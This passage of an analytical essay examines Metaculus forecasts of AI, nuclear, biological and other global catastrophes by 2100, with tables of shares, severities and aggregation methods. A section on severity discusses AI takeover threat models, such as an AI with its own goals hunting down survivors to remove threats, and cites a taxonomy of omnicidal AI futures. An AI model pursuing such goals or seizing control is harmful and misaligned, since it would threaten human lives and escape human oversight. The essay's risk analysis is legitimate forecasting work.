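In early 2025, *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, multiplied a 33 percent chance of a global catastrophe by a 40 percent chance that AI would be the cause, which gave a 13.2 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 52 percent on the overall question and from 15 to 75 percent on the AI question. Multiplying the two lower quartiles gives 2 percent, and the two upper quartiles give 39 percent. If ranking the forecasters from lowest to highest answer produced the same order on both questions, half of their implied risks would lie between those figures.

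The newest available answers are from different months. Tamay's overall question stood at 35 percent in late October 2025, with 413 forecasters, the same percentage as in August. The AI share was 25 percent in June 2026, according to Tamay's question page. Multiplied out:

0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875

The implied risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is therefore about 9 percent, down from 13 percent. Nearly all of the fall came from a decrease in the share of the risk given to AI, since the forecast for global catastrophe overall had changed little since early 2025.

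The two readings are about eight months apart, which adds some uncertainty, and the overall answer also moves over shorter periods. About two weeks before the late October reading, the page for jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017), another Metaculus question, listed the overall answer at 33 percent, which would imply a risk of 8.3 percent. There were 413 forecasters both times, so the change didn't come from newcomers. If the overall answer had reached 40 percent by June 2026, the implied risk would be 10 percent, and if it had fallen to 30 percent, the risk would be 7.5 percent.

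Disagreement among forecasters affects the implied risk much more than these movements do. With the AI share held at 25 percent, the middle half of answers to the overall catastrophe question in August 2025 implies AI risks from 2.5 to 15 percent. The 9 percent figure is a product of medians, so it is closer to a typical forecaster's view than to the average of everyone's implied risks. That average is probably higher, because people who expect an AI catastrophe tend to give high answers to both questions.

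In mid-2026, the Metaculus forecast on the AI severity question was 30 percent, with 329 forecasters. Including this estimate brings the implied risk of near extinction from AI to about 2.6 percent.

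## What share of the risk did forecasters give to AI, nuclear war, biology and other causes?

Forecasters gave AI the largest share of the risk, slightly more than biotechnology or nuclear war. The AI share on Tamay's AI cause question was 25 percent in June 2026. The latest answers for biotechnology and nuclear war, both from 2025, were 23 and 22 percent. "Other risks" had 20.6 percent, climate change or geoengineering 10, natural pandemics 9 and nanotechnology 2. Multiplied by the overall answer of 35 percent, these shares imply a risk by 2100 of about 9 percent for AI, 8 percent each for biotechnology and nuclear war, 7 percent for other risks, between 3 and 4 percent each for climate and natural pandemics, and under 1 percent for nanotechnology.

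AI's lead was much larger in early 2025. The table lists only community predictions. Within each cause, the rows are sorted by the number of forecasters where it is known, because that number grows over time and is a more reliable guide to their order than the dates.

| Cause | Community prediction | Middle half | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 22% | – | 244 predictions | about 2021 |
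| AI | 35% | – | 368 | September 2024 |
| AI | 36.9% | 15–75% | 380 | – |
| AI | 40% | 15–75% | – | early 2025 |
| AI | 30% | 10–66.6% | 384 | – |
| AI | 28% | – | 434 | November 2025 |
| AI | 25% | – | 468 | June 2026 |
| Nuclear war | 26% | – | 244 | – |
| Nuclear war | 27% | – | – | September 2024 |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 12–38% | 272 | 2025 |
| Biotechnology | 27% | – | 217 | – |
| Biotechnology | 27% | – | 219 | November 2024 |
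| Biotechnology | 23% | 15–35% | 220 | early 2025 |
| Biotechnology | 23% | 15–35% | 222 | mid-2025 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 5% | – | 261 | September 2024 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 9% | 2–25% | 265 | – |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | – | 283 | – |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 5–17% | 72 | – |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | – | 77 | October 2025 |
| Nanotechnology | 3% | – | – | September 2024 |
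| Nanotechnology | 2.5% | – | – | mid-2025 |
| Nanotechnology | 2% | – | 183 | November 2025 |
| Other risks | 20.6% | 10–25% | 30 | late 2024 |
| Other risks | 20.6% | – | 33 | – |

A dash means the figure or date is unknown. The first AI row counts predictions, not people, and one person can make several.

Forecasters disagree more about AI than about any other cause. When Tamay's AI question had 384 forecasters, the middle half of the answers covered almost 57 percentage points. On the biotechnology question, the middle half ran from 15 to 35 percent, a range of 20 points, according to Tamay's page for mid-2025. The lower quartile for AI, 10 percent, is below those for biotechnology and nuclear war. AI still comes first because people who think it would almost certainly be the cause outweigh its sceptics. The upper quartile for AI is about two-thirds, compared with 38 percent for nuclear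 war.

In September 2024, the median on Tamay's climate question was 5 percent but the mean was 18.5 percent, because most forecasters thought climate was an unlikely cause of sudden mass death while a minority gave it a much higher probability. The gaps were smaller on the other large questions that autumn. The mean for AI was 40.2 percent against a median of 35, and the mean for biotechnology was 29.4 percent against a median of 27. Ranking the causes by mean instead of median would keep the same cause first but put climate much closer to the rest.

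The figure for "other risks" comes from the fewest forecasters, but it matches the combined answers for climate, natural pandemics and nanotechnology, which add up to 21 percent. Three more people joined Tamay's "other risks" question after late 2024, and its median did not change. Their forecasts would carry more than a quarter of the weight if nobody else had updated, so they probably either agreed with the earlier forecasters or gave answers on both sides of the median.

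### How AI moved into first place

Besiroglu's summary tables cover part of the gap between 2021 and 2024. They use the Metaculus Prediction, which weighted forecasters by their track records, so their figures are a separate series from the community predictions above. In the first version of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, AI was almost level with nuclear war and biotechnology. Besiroglu later published figures dated 19 June 2022 and 24 September 2023.

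| Cause | Implied risk, February 2021 | Implied risk, June 2022 | Implied risk, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.99% | 3.06% | 6.16% |
| Nuclear war | 4.18% | 1.87% | 2.86% |
| Biotechnology | 4.18% | 2.21% | 1.52% |
| Other risks | – | 1.36% | 1.52% |
| Natural pandemics | – | 0.51% | 0.62% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 1.71% | 0.51% | 0.00% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.57% | 0.17% | 0.02% |

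AI moved into first place some time between February 2021 and June 2022, although its own implied risk was falling. All seven of the 2022 figures, in hundredths of a percentage point, are multiples of 17, so the answer to the overall question was almost certainly 17 percent. Dividing each figure by 17 percent gives AI a share of 18 percent, biotechnology 13, nuclear war 11, other risks 8, climate and natural pandemics 3 each, and nanotechnology 1. AI's share had fallen by three points since February 2021, while biotechnology's had fallen by nine and nuclear war's by eleven, which helps to explain how AI came to rank first.

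The nuclear share halved, which is odd because Russia had begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months before the June 2022 figures. Forecasters may have moved probability to the questions on natural pandemics and other risks, which opened in late 2021. But those two questions could account for at most 11 of the 20 points that nuclear war and biotechnology lost.

AI's implied risk doubled over the next 15 months. By September 2023 it exceeded the combined 5.9 percent for nuclear war, biotechnology and other risks. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the timing suggests that visible progress in AI changed people's minds. That progress can't have been the only influence, because the nuclear figure also rose by half. The 2023 figures have no large common factor, so they don't show how much of AI's increase came from its share and how much from the overall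 answer. But the ratios between causes don't depend on the overall answer, and AI's risk rose from 1.6 to 2.2 times the nuclear risk and from 1.4 to 4.1 times the biotechnology risk.

Besiroglu did not revise all of the text around the table to match the 2023 figures. The text still describes nuclear war and bioengineered pathogens as the most likely sources of a major catastrophe, although AI had overtaken both. It also gives a total of about 17 percent on the assumption that the causes are independent, but the 2023 figures give 12.2 percent on that assumption. The 17 percent is probably the answer to the overall question from June 2022.

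AI also moved ahead in the community predictions. At one point after the last cause question opened in December 2021, the community gave AI 34 percent, nuclear war 30, biotechnology 27, other risks 21, natural pandemics 11, climate 6 and nanotechnology 3. In Tamay's September 2024 figures, AI was eight points ahead of nuclear war. That lead has since shrunk to about three points. The latest AI figure is newer than the other two, so it is uncertain whether AI is still first.

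### Reasons for the ranking

Metaculus doesn't require people to explain their forecasts, and few do. The AI question had 45 comments in June 2026, fewer than one for every ten forecasters. The climate question had 52 by September 2024, despite its low median and much smaller group of forecasters. Related forecasts and discussions elsewhere give a better idea of why people might have chosen these numbers.

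The risk from AI depends heavily on when very capable systems arrive. Tamay's introduction to the AI question cited a 2017 survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance by 2062. Respondents gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI. Forecasters now expect human-level AI much sooner. In June 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system was February 2033, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2029 to June 2041. Nearly all of the distribution falls within the period that the Ragnarök questions cover.

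Forecasters also think that general AI would be more dangerous if it arrived early. *Probability of AI caused disaster* lists Metaculus estimates of existential risk by arrival date: 50 percent if general AI comes between 2025 and 2030, 29 percent for the 2030s, 12 percent for 2040 to 2060 and 8 percent for the rest of the century. The post itself argues that people will steal, leak or openly release advanced models before governments restrict access, which would let malicious or careless users cause increasingly large incidents. Some of those incidents would count under another cause, such as biotechnology, if the AI question were read narrowly.

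The nuclear forecast combines two uncertainties, whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon and how far the war would spread. In 2025, the forecast listed beside Tamay's nuclear question gave a 28 percent chance of a nuclear detonation as an act of war by 2050. If that rate stayed constant, the chance by 2100 would be about 63 percent:

1 − 0.72³ ≈ 0.63

The implied risk of a nuclear catastrophe is 35 percent times 22 percent, or 7.7 percent. On these assumptions, about one in eight futures with a nuclear attack would also have a nuclear war that reduces the human population by a tenth. Most forecasters evidently expect a first strike to stay limited, or at least to kill far fewer than 830 million people.

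*What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* describes the arguments made in the XPT, a separate forecasting tournament on catastrophic risks held in 2022. Participants struggled to choose a base rate for such a rare event, and much of their disagreement about extinction came from uncertainty about nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. That uncertainty should also matter for the Ragnarök questions, because a war that killed 200 million people directly would reach their 10 percent threshold only if famine killed several times as many.

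Forecasters think an engineered organism is about two and a half times as likely as a natural disease to cause a global catastrophe. The death tolls of past pandemics give some support for a low estimate for natural disease. No comparable record exists for engineered organisms, so forecasters have to judge how easily someone could make a pathogen worse than anything in nature, and whether anyone would release it.

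Metaculus' *Pandemic series* (2016) put the chance of a major natural pandemic by 2026 at 10 percent. That question closed on 1 January 2020, one day after Chinese authorities reported the cluster of pneumonia cases that turned out to be COVID-19. By the time the Ragnarök question on natural pandemics opened, its forecasters had seen a pandemic kill millions. They have still kept natural pandemics' share of the risk close to 10 percent, which makes sense because COVID-19 fell far short of the threshold for a global catastrophe.

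The five-year window is a strong reason to give climate change a low share, because heat, crop failures and displacement could kill many people but too slowly to meet the threshold within five years. A forecaster who expects enormous harm from climate change can therefore still answer 2 percent. Only a faster mechanism, such as simultaneous harvest failures in several major farming regions, would justify a high answer. A war over water or farmland would be hard to classify, for the same reasons as a war over AI.

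### A smaller share can come with a higher risk

The AI share is AI's portion of the total risk, so it can fall even when the risk from AI does not. Suppose the risk from AI stays at 10 percent while the risk from all other causes rises from 10 to 30 percent. If the causes are mutually exclusive, the total risk rises from 20 to 40 percent and the AI share falls from 50 to 25 percent.

The overall answer has risen since the early years of the series, though not steadily. It was 24 percent in about 2021 and 36 percent in March 2024, but Tamay's overall question was down to 30 percent that autumn, when it had 347 forecasters. It rose to 33 percent in early 2025 and then to 35 percent. The forecasts also became more spread out. When Tamay's question had 368 forecasters, the middle half of forecasts ran from 15 to 50 percent. In August 2025, with 30 more forecasters, it ran from 10 to 60 percent,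 around the same median.

Multiplying each overall answer by the AI share from about the same time separates the AI risk from the rest:

| Period | Overall answer | AI share | Implied AI risk | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2021 | 24% | 22% | 5.3% | 18.7% |
| Autumn 2024 | 30% | 35% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 13.2% | 19.8% |
| Late 2025 | 35% | 28% | 9.8% | 25.2% |
| Mid-2026 | 35% | 25% | 8.75% | 26.25% |

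The last row uses the overall answer from October 2025. Its AI share is three percentage points higher than in 2021, but the implied AI risk is about two-thirds higher, mostly because the overall answer rose. By early 2025, the overall answer had risen nine percentage points, and AI accounted for almost eight of them.

Since then the implied AI risk has fallen by a third, slightly less than the share, which fell by three-eighths. With a share of 25 percent, the forecast for the overall risk of catastrophe would have had to reach about 53 percent to keep the implied AI risk at 13.2 percent, and it stayed well below that.

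The remainder grew by nearly six points from autumn 2024 to 2025, but forecasters' answers on the other dangers give little evidence that they became more worried about them. The implied nuclear risk fell from 8.1 to 7.7 percent and the biotechnology risk stayed at about 8 percent. Only the climate risk rose much, from 1.5 to 3.5 percent. The answers to the cause questions had added up to well over 100 percent in 2024, so part of the fall in the AI share removed an overlap without moving any risk to another cause.

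### Possible reasons for the fall since early 2025

New forecasters are the obvious explanation for the fall from 36.9 percent on Tamay's AI question to 25 percent in June 2026. In that time 88 people joined, and Metaculus' formula would give them about nine-tenths of the total weight if all 468 forecasts were still active. The newcomers may have had different views. A commenter on *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* suggested that people with a special interest in existential risk are more likely to answer such questions. If the early forecasters included proportionately more of these people, a broader group would lower the AI share, but the totals don't show whether the group became broader.

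Some earlier forecasters probably lowered or withdrew their answers during the steepest part of the fall, when the AI share dropped from 36.9 to 30 percent. The number of forecasters rose by only four in that time, from 380 to 384, and those four would have had about a tenth of the weight. Even if all four had answered close to zero, the median would have fallen only to about 32 percent, assuming forecasts were spread evenly between the lower quartile and the median.

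Biotechnology offers clearer evidence that existing forecasters changed their answers. Its share fell from 27 percent on Tamay's page of November 2024 to 23 percent on the page of early 2025, while the number of forecasters rose by one. A single new forecast among 220 has about 3.5 percent of the weight, enough to move that median by roughly one point, so most of the four-point fall must have come from people who had already answered. Some of them may have updated several questions in the series at once, which would help explain why the AI and biotechnology shares fell at around the same time.

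After that first drop, the AI share fell gradually, from 30 to 28 percent as another 50 forecasters joined, and then to 25 percent with 34 more. The newcomers' forecasts could account for all of this later decline, even if their opinions were not very different from those of earlier forecasters.

Later expected dates for general AI may have contributed to the fall in the AI share. In early 2025, *Probability of AI caused disaster* reported about a 50 percent chance or more of general AI before 2030, depending on the definition and the forecasting site. By June 2026, the lower quartile of Metaculus' date for general AI was March 2029, so the chance of arrival before 2030 was not far above 25 percent. If a fifth of the probability moved from the late 2020s to the 2030s, existential risk would fall by about four percentage points, based on the risk estimates by arrival date. However, the definitions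 differ, so expectations may have shifted less than these figures suggest, and the people who forecast arrival dates may not be those who lowered the AI share.

Greater fear of nuclear war or engineered pathogens probably didn't cause the fall in AI's share, since their shares fell too. Forecasters also came to expect fewer deaths from an AI catastrophe, which suggests that they were reconsidering AI itself and not just comparing it with new competing risks.

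Forecasters may have become more confident that governments will control AI. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 85 percent chance that the United States would pass a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030. Such a law would address the theft and leaks that *Probability of AI caused disaster* warned about. But only 59 people answered that question, and no evidence links their optimism to the AI share.

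## Would an AI catastrophe kill almost everyone, and how do other causes compare?

Forecasters put the chance of near extinction at 30 percent if AI causes a global catastrophe. The chance is 7 percent if the cause is biological, according to Tamay's question page in 2026, and 5 percent if it is nuclear. Only nanotechnology has a higher figure than AI, but just 83 people have answered that question.

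| Cause | Chance of near extinction, given a catastrophe | Middle half | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 48% | – | 83 |
| AI | 30% | – | 329 |
| Other risk | 23.9% | 15–37% | 34 |
| Biological | 7% | 4–15% | 166 |
| Nuclear war | 5% | – | 196 |
| Climate disaster | 1% | – | 194 |
| Natural pandemics | 1% | 1–1.4% | 18 |

The middle halves for "other risk" and biology come from slightly earlier readings, with 30 and 147 forecasters.

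If doubling the death toll always halved the chance of a disaster that large, a 95 percent loss would be 10/95 as likely as a 10 percent loss, and the answer to every severity question would be about 11 percent. Forecasters give lower figures for war, disease and climate, which suggests they expect something to stop these disasters as they grow. Their figures for AI and nanotechnology are far higher than 11 percent.

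Nanotechnology's share of the risk is only 2 percent. People who suppose that such an unlikely catastrophe has happened probably picture self-replicating machines spreading with no obvious limit. "Other risk" is similar, because nobody can say what would limit an unnamed danger. On climate, a small group gave much higher probabilities than the median, and the mean was 6.6 percent when Tamay's question had 188 forecasters.

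### Why war and disease might stop short

A nuclear war ends when the two sides have no weapons left or no one left to launch them. The soot in the upper atmosphere would clear over the following years, and countries far from the fighting would have some chance of feeding themselves until then.

An epidemic can end before it infects everyone because it runs short of people to infect. In the simplest textbook model, a disease that each early case passes to three others infects about 94 percent of the population. Even if the disease killed everyone it infected, the death toll would fall just short of near extinction. The model leaves out quarantines and remote islands, which would lower the toll, and hunger and the collapse of hospitals, which would raise it.

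The background to Tamay's biological severity question gave forecasters two very different estimates of extinction risk. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford gave engineered pandemics a 2 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and natural pandemics 0.05 percent. An extrapolation from historical data put the chance of an attack that kills more than five billion people at about 1.4 in a million per year, with a 10 percent chance that such an attack leads to extinction. Over 80 years, that implies about a 1 in 90,000 chance of extinction from an attack, more than a thousand times lower than the conference's figure for engineered pandemics.

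The severity answer has nevertheless changed little, from 9 percent to 8 and then 7. The severity question covers only how far such a pathogen would spread, and forecasters can agree on that even if they disagree enormously about whether anyone will release one.

### Why AI might not

The main argument for a higher AI figure is that an AI with goals of its own could adapt its methods to reach people who were hiding from it, which a virus doesn't do. An AI that had killed a billion people to remove a threat would have reason to continue, since the survivors could cut its power or build a rival system, and each further loss would leave them less able to resist.

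Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, classify ways AI could kill all or almost all humans. They present these as possibilities that people can work to avoid. Such a taxonomy can show that there are many ways AI could cause near extinction, but the severity question also depends on how many AI catastrophes would kill fewer people.

A commenter on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* goes further, saying that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. Manifold is a site where people bet mostly with play money, and the commenter is apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks AI is very likely to cause human extinction. The commenter thought the most likely exception would be a person using an AI short of superintelligence to create a pandemic, and wondered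 whether that "would even count".

That exception supports an important reply. A virus that a terrorist designs with AI would die out like any other virus. A government that uses autonomous weapons to win a war usually wants some people to survive so it can govern them. Accidents can be limited too. An AI that wrecks power grids and ports could starve a tenth of humanity without aiming to kill the rest, and people could repair the damage.

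The answer therefore depends on which kinds of AI catastrophe a forecaster thinks are most likely. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI takeovers that kill at least a tenth of humanity would lead to near extinction 90 percent of the time, and that accidents and misuse that kill as many people would do so 10 percent of the time. If one thinks a quarter of AI catastrophes would be takeovers and the other thinks nearly three-quarters would be, the first should answer 30 percent and the second 68 percent.

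A takeover might also leave most people alive, because an AI that already controlled the world's weapons and factories might gain little from killing them and would at first need them to keep the power stations running. Metaculus' *Will there be a positive transition to a world with radically smarter-than-human* (2020) stood at 50 percent in autumn 2025, when the implied risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about 10 percent. The transition question runs to 2300, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but forecasters seem to expect many bad outcomes that kill less than a tenth of humanity.

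*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025, in *Scientific American*) argues that causing human extinction would not be easy, even for AI. A weapon that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave 830,000 alive. Sceptics also point out that millions of people live in very remote places, where an AI would have little reason to make the great effort of finding them. These are good objections to a forecast of complete extinction, but they matter much less at the 95 percent threshold, because an AI could cause near extinction without reaching any remote villages.

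Hunting down survivors could also take time. Forecasters on Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) estimated that the last human would die in February 2046. The median date for an AI catastrophe this century was April 2036, about ten years earlier. The gap is only a rough guide, because different people answered the two questions, under different conditions. A ten-year decline would fit well within the 25 years that the definition of near extinction allows.

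### How the AI answer moved from 68 percent to 30

The answer to the AI severity question has changed far more than any other in the series.

| Date | AI severity answer | Middle half | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | 51% | – | 155 predictions |
| September 2024 | 65% | – | – |
| October 2024 | 68% | – | 226 |
| Early 2025 | 50% | 15–87.5% | – |
| – | 45% | 13–86% | 241 |
| August 2025 | 22% | – | – |
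| Autumn 2025 | 25–26% | – | 299 |
| Late October 2025 | 30% | – | 304 |
| Mid-2026 | 30% | – | 329 |

A median is unstable when forecasts cluster at opposite ends of the scale. If five of eleven forecasters answer 10 percent and six answer 90, the median is 90 percent. If two more forecasters then answer 10 percent, the median drops to 10, although the average falls only from 54 to 47. If the original eleven had each given a different whole percentage from 45 to 55, the same two additions would have moved the median only from 50 to 49.

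The AI severity question resembles the divided group. When Tamay's question had 241 forecasters, the middle half ran from 13 to 86 percent, so half of the forecasts, by weight, were below 13 or above 86. Evenly spread forecasts would have had a middle half of 25 to 75, so the AI forecasters were more polarised than that. Few of them were near the median, so a small number of changed forecasts could easily move it.

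By comparison, the median on the biology question was 9 percent, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 4 to 15 percent. Suppose a batch of very low forecasts arrived on each question and carried a tenth of the total weight. If forecasts are spread evenly between the lower quartile and the median, the AI median would fall by about seven points and the biology median by one. Metaculus weights recent forecasts so heavily that only three new forecasters would make up a tenth of the weight on the AI question.

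New forecasters could therefore account for most of the fall. In October 2024, the median on Tamay's question was 68 percent and the mean was 60 percent, so a substantial minority already gave low answers. Fifteen more people had joined by the time the median was 45 percent. They would have had about 40 percent of the weight even if every earlier forecast still counted, which is more than enough to move the median of a divided group by 23 points. By autumn 2025, the people who had joined since the 45 percent reading would together have had about 85 percent of the weight.

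The median also rose that autumn with only five more forecasters, from 26 percent with 299 on Metaculus to 30 percent with 304 on Tamay's page. Those five would have had about a seventh of the weight. The median may have become steadier since then. By mid-2026 another 25 people had joined, who together had about half the weight, and the median was again 30 percent. The middle half of the forecasts is not available for that reading, so it is unclear whether forecasters now agree more or whether high and low answers happen to balance at the same point.

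A change in how people read the questions can't explain the fall by itself. Counting AI-assisted attacks as AI catastrophes would lower the severity but raise AI's share, and both fell between October 2024 and mid-2026. Suppose that 100 global catastrophes include 10 AI takeovers and 20 viruses that terrorists design with AI help, and that nine of the takeovers and two of the viruses reach near extinction. A forecaster who counts only the takeovers as AI catastrophes gives AI a share of 10 percent and a severity of 90 percent. One who also counts the viruses gives a share of 30 percent and a severity of 37 percent. The number of near-extinction cases attributed to AI rises only from 9 to 11.

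### AI's part of the near-extinction risk

The first version of *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* also had a column for near extinction, which Besiroglu updated along with the rest of the table. These figures are also weighted by forecasters' track records.

| Cause | February 2021 | June 2022 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.88% | 1.56% | 3.39% |
| Other risks | – | 0.11% | 0.13% |
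| Biotechnology | 0.17% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Nuclear war | 0.29% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Nanotechnology | – | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Sum | 2.36% | 1.87% | 3.66% |

Dividing the near-extinction risk for AI by the catastrophe risk for AI cancels the overall answer and the AI share, which leaves the severity:

- February 2021: 1.88 / 3.99 = 47 percent
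- June 2022: 1.56 / 3.06 = 51 percent
- September 2023: 3.39 / 6.16 = 55 percent

The same division for nuclear war gives 7, 3 and 2 percent.

In September 2023, AI made up 93 percent of the near-extinction risk in the table but 49 percent of the catastrophe risk. AI's catastrophe risk was a little over twice that of nuclear war, while its near-extinction risk was more than 50 times as high. Nearly all of that difference came from the severity questions, where forecasters gave an AI catastrophe a 55 percent chance of causing near-extinction and a nuclear one a 2 percent chance. AI's share of the near-extinction risk was lower in the earlier tables, at 80 percent in 2021 and 83 percent in 2022.

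Besiroglu wrote that near extinction was "at least 5-times" more likely to come from AI than from the other listed dangers combined. The June 2022 figures barely support this. The 1.56 percent for AI is 5.03 times the 0.31 percent total for the other causes, and rounding alone could put the true ratio anywhere from about 4.7 to 5.5. The table also has no near-extinction figure for natural pandemics. With a severity of 1 percent, they would add about 0.005 percentage points to the other causes' total and lower the ratio to 4.95.

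In September 2023, the other causes added up to 0.27 percent and AI was 12.6 times as likely as the others combined, so the claim had become a large understatement. The original version of the post claimed only that AI was at least six times as likely as nuclear war to cause near extinction. The 2021 figures support that weaker claim, with a ratio of 6.5, but AI was then only 3.9 times as likely as the other listed causes combined.

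The recent community predictions don't support Besiroglu's claim. The table below multiplies the overall answer of 35 percent by each cause's latest share and severity.

| Cause | Share | Severity | Implied risk of near extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 30% | 2.6% |
| Other risks | 20.6% | 23.9% | 1.7% |
| Biotechnology | 23% | 7% | 0.6% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Nanotechnology | 2% | 48% | 0.3% |
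| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 1% | 0.04% |
| Natural pandemics | 9% | 1% | 0.03% |

AI still comes first, but with less than half of the total (46 percent). More than half of the non-AI risk comes from "other risks", where about 30 people have answered each question. AI is almost seven times as likely as nuclear war to cause near extinction, although their shares of the catastrophe risk are nearly equal. These figures aren't weighted by forecasters' track records, so the difference from 2023 is partly due to the change in method.

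Near extinction can still leave hundreds of millions of people alive, and forecasters have also considered smaller populations. On lbiii's (2024) question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, 76 people gave a 2 percent chance. Compared with 2.6 percent for near extinction, that would mean about three in four near extinctions from AI leave fewer than 5,000 survivors. On another question, 44 forecasters gave a 22 percent chance of extinction within 20 years if the population falls below 400 million from any cause. The difference fits the idea that an AI would continue to reduce the population after other disasters would have stopped. However, lbiii's question also covers events in which AI was necessary but not the main cause, so the true proportion under the Ragnarök definition may be lower.

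In October 2024, when the AI severity answer was at its highest recorded level, the implied risk of near extinction from AI was 7.5 percent:

0.30 × 0.37 × 0.68 ≈ 0.075

By mid-2026 the implied risk had fallen by about two-thirds, to the 2.6 percent in the table, mostly because the severity answer fell. With nothing else changed, the implied risk would be about 6 percent if that answer returned to 68 percent, and 1.9 percent if it returned to its August 2025 level of 22 percent. A risk of 2.6 percent is about one chance in 38 that an AI catastrophe this century will bring humanity close to extinction.

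## Why do two ways of pooling the same forecasts give such different answers?

The implied risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 6.16 percent in September 2023 and 13.2 percent in early 2025. Besiroglu calculated the earlier figure from Metaculus Predictions, which weight forecasters by their track records. The later figure comes from community predictions, which are medians. The figures differ in both date and method, and either difference could explain a gap this large. The implied AI risk had already doubled between June 2022 and September 2023, even though Besiroglu used the same aggregate both times.

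The nearest thing to a comparison on a single date comes from about 2021.

| | Community prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall answer | 24% | 19% | 1.26 |
| AI share | 22% | 21% | 1.05 |
| AI severity answer | 51% | 47% | 1.09 |
| Implied risk of AI catastrophe | 5.3% | 4.0% | 1.32 |
| Implied risk of near extinction from AI | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.43 |

The community's severity answer is undated, but it pools only 155 predictions, so it is an early one. The two aggregates differed by about a quarter on the overall question and by much less on the two AI questions. All three differences are in the same direction, however, so they compound when the answers are multiplied.

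The community's implied AI risk for a catastrophe fell from 9.7 percent to 5.3 percent by about 2021, so community figures from a little earlier make the gap look much wider. The 9.7 percent comes from a comment in *forecasting thread existential risk*, an online discussion, which also gave 7.5 percent for near extinction. These earlier figures are 2.4 and 4 times Besiroglu's figures of February 2021, but most of the difference for catastrophe came from the date.

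By 2023 the method seems to have mattered more, and it probably accounts for most of the gap, although no published pair of figures from the same month confirms this. If the community's figure had still been a third higher than Besiroglu's in September 2023, it would have been about 8 percent, and most of the rise to 13.2 percent would have happened afterwards. But the community's overall answer was already 36 percent in March 2024, and its AI share was 35 percent that September. Together these imply 12.6 percent, so the later date can explain very little of the gap.

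### Near extinction at 12 percent, or at 3.5

In July 2025 Michael Dickens compared the two aggregates in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk*. The community predictions for the series implied a 12.16 percent chance of near extinction from all causes, while the Metaculus Predictions implied 3.66 percent.

These figures also come from different dates. The 3.66 percent exactly matches the total of the near-extinction column in Besiroglu's table of September 2023, and Metaculus had deprecated the Metaculus Prediction eight months before Dickens wrote. The 12.16 percent is probably old too. Multiplying out the community answers gives about 11 or 12 percent for 2024 and about 10 percent for early 2025.

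A commenter on the post reached a similarly low number without the Metaculus Prediction. Metaculus has a separate question on whether a global catastrophe, whatever its cause, would reduce the population by 95 percent or more. Its community prediction was 10 percent, and the overall answer was 35 percent:

0.35 × 0.10 = 0.035

Calculating the risk from the questions in a different way thus lowered it about as much as changing the aggregate did. To match Dickens's 12.16 percent, forecasters on the separate question would have had to answer 35 percent instead of 10. The two calculations now give closer results. With the mid-2026 answers, adding up the causes gives 5.7 percent, because forecasters now expect an AI catastrophe to be less severe.

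Treating the causes as mutually exclusive rather than independent makes little difference by comparison. In *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, Tamay calculated the risk of near extinction as 3.67 percent if the causes are mutually exclusive and 3.64 percent if they are independent. Even if other causes led to near extinction only in futures where AI also did, the total would still be 2.6 percent, the risk from AI alone.

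### Shares that add up to 132 percent, or to 57

The two aggregates also divide the risk differently among the causes. The table compares the community shares, which have no exact date but come from after December 2021, with the Metaculus Prediction shares reconstructed for June 2022. The rescaled columns divide each share by its aggregate's total.

| Cause | Community share | Rescaled | Metaculus Prediction share | Rescaled |
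|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 34% | 26% | 18% | 32% |
| Nuclear war | 30% | 23% | 11% | 19% |
| Biotechnology | 27% | 20% | 13% | 23% |
| Other risks | 21% | 16% | 8% | 14% |
| Natural pandemics | 11% | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 6% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology | 3% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Sum | 132% | 100% | 57% | 100% |

A consistent forecaster's shares must add up to at least 100 percent, because "other risks" covers any cause not named, and they can add up to more because causes can overlap. The shares in the Metaculus Predictions fall 43 points short of 100 percent, so the gap must come from inconsistent answers or from the pooling.

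Readers have still tried to estimate the risk from unknown causes by subtracting the listed risks from the overall risk. In May 2021 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thought that the listed causes and the overall risk both came to about 14 percent, and asked whether this left little room for an unknown cause. Two replies in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* pointed out that different people had answered each question, and one advised against drawing that conclusion. Todd then suggested asking about unlisted causes directly, and the "other risks" question opened that December.

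Subtracting the shares of the named risks from 100 percent is an unreliable way to estimate the share of everything else. The five shares of February 2021 totalled 77 percent, which left 23 percent. When forecasters could answer for "other risks" and natural pandemics directly, the combined share of the two was 11 percent in the Metaculus Predictions and 32 percent in the community predictions.

### Why the community shares exceed 100 percent

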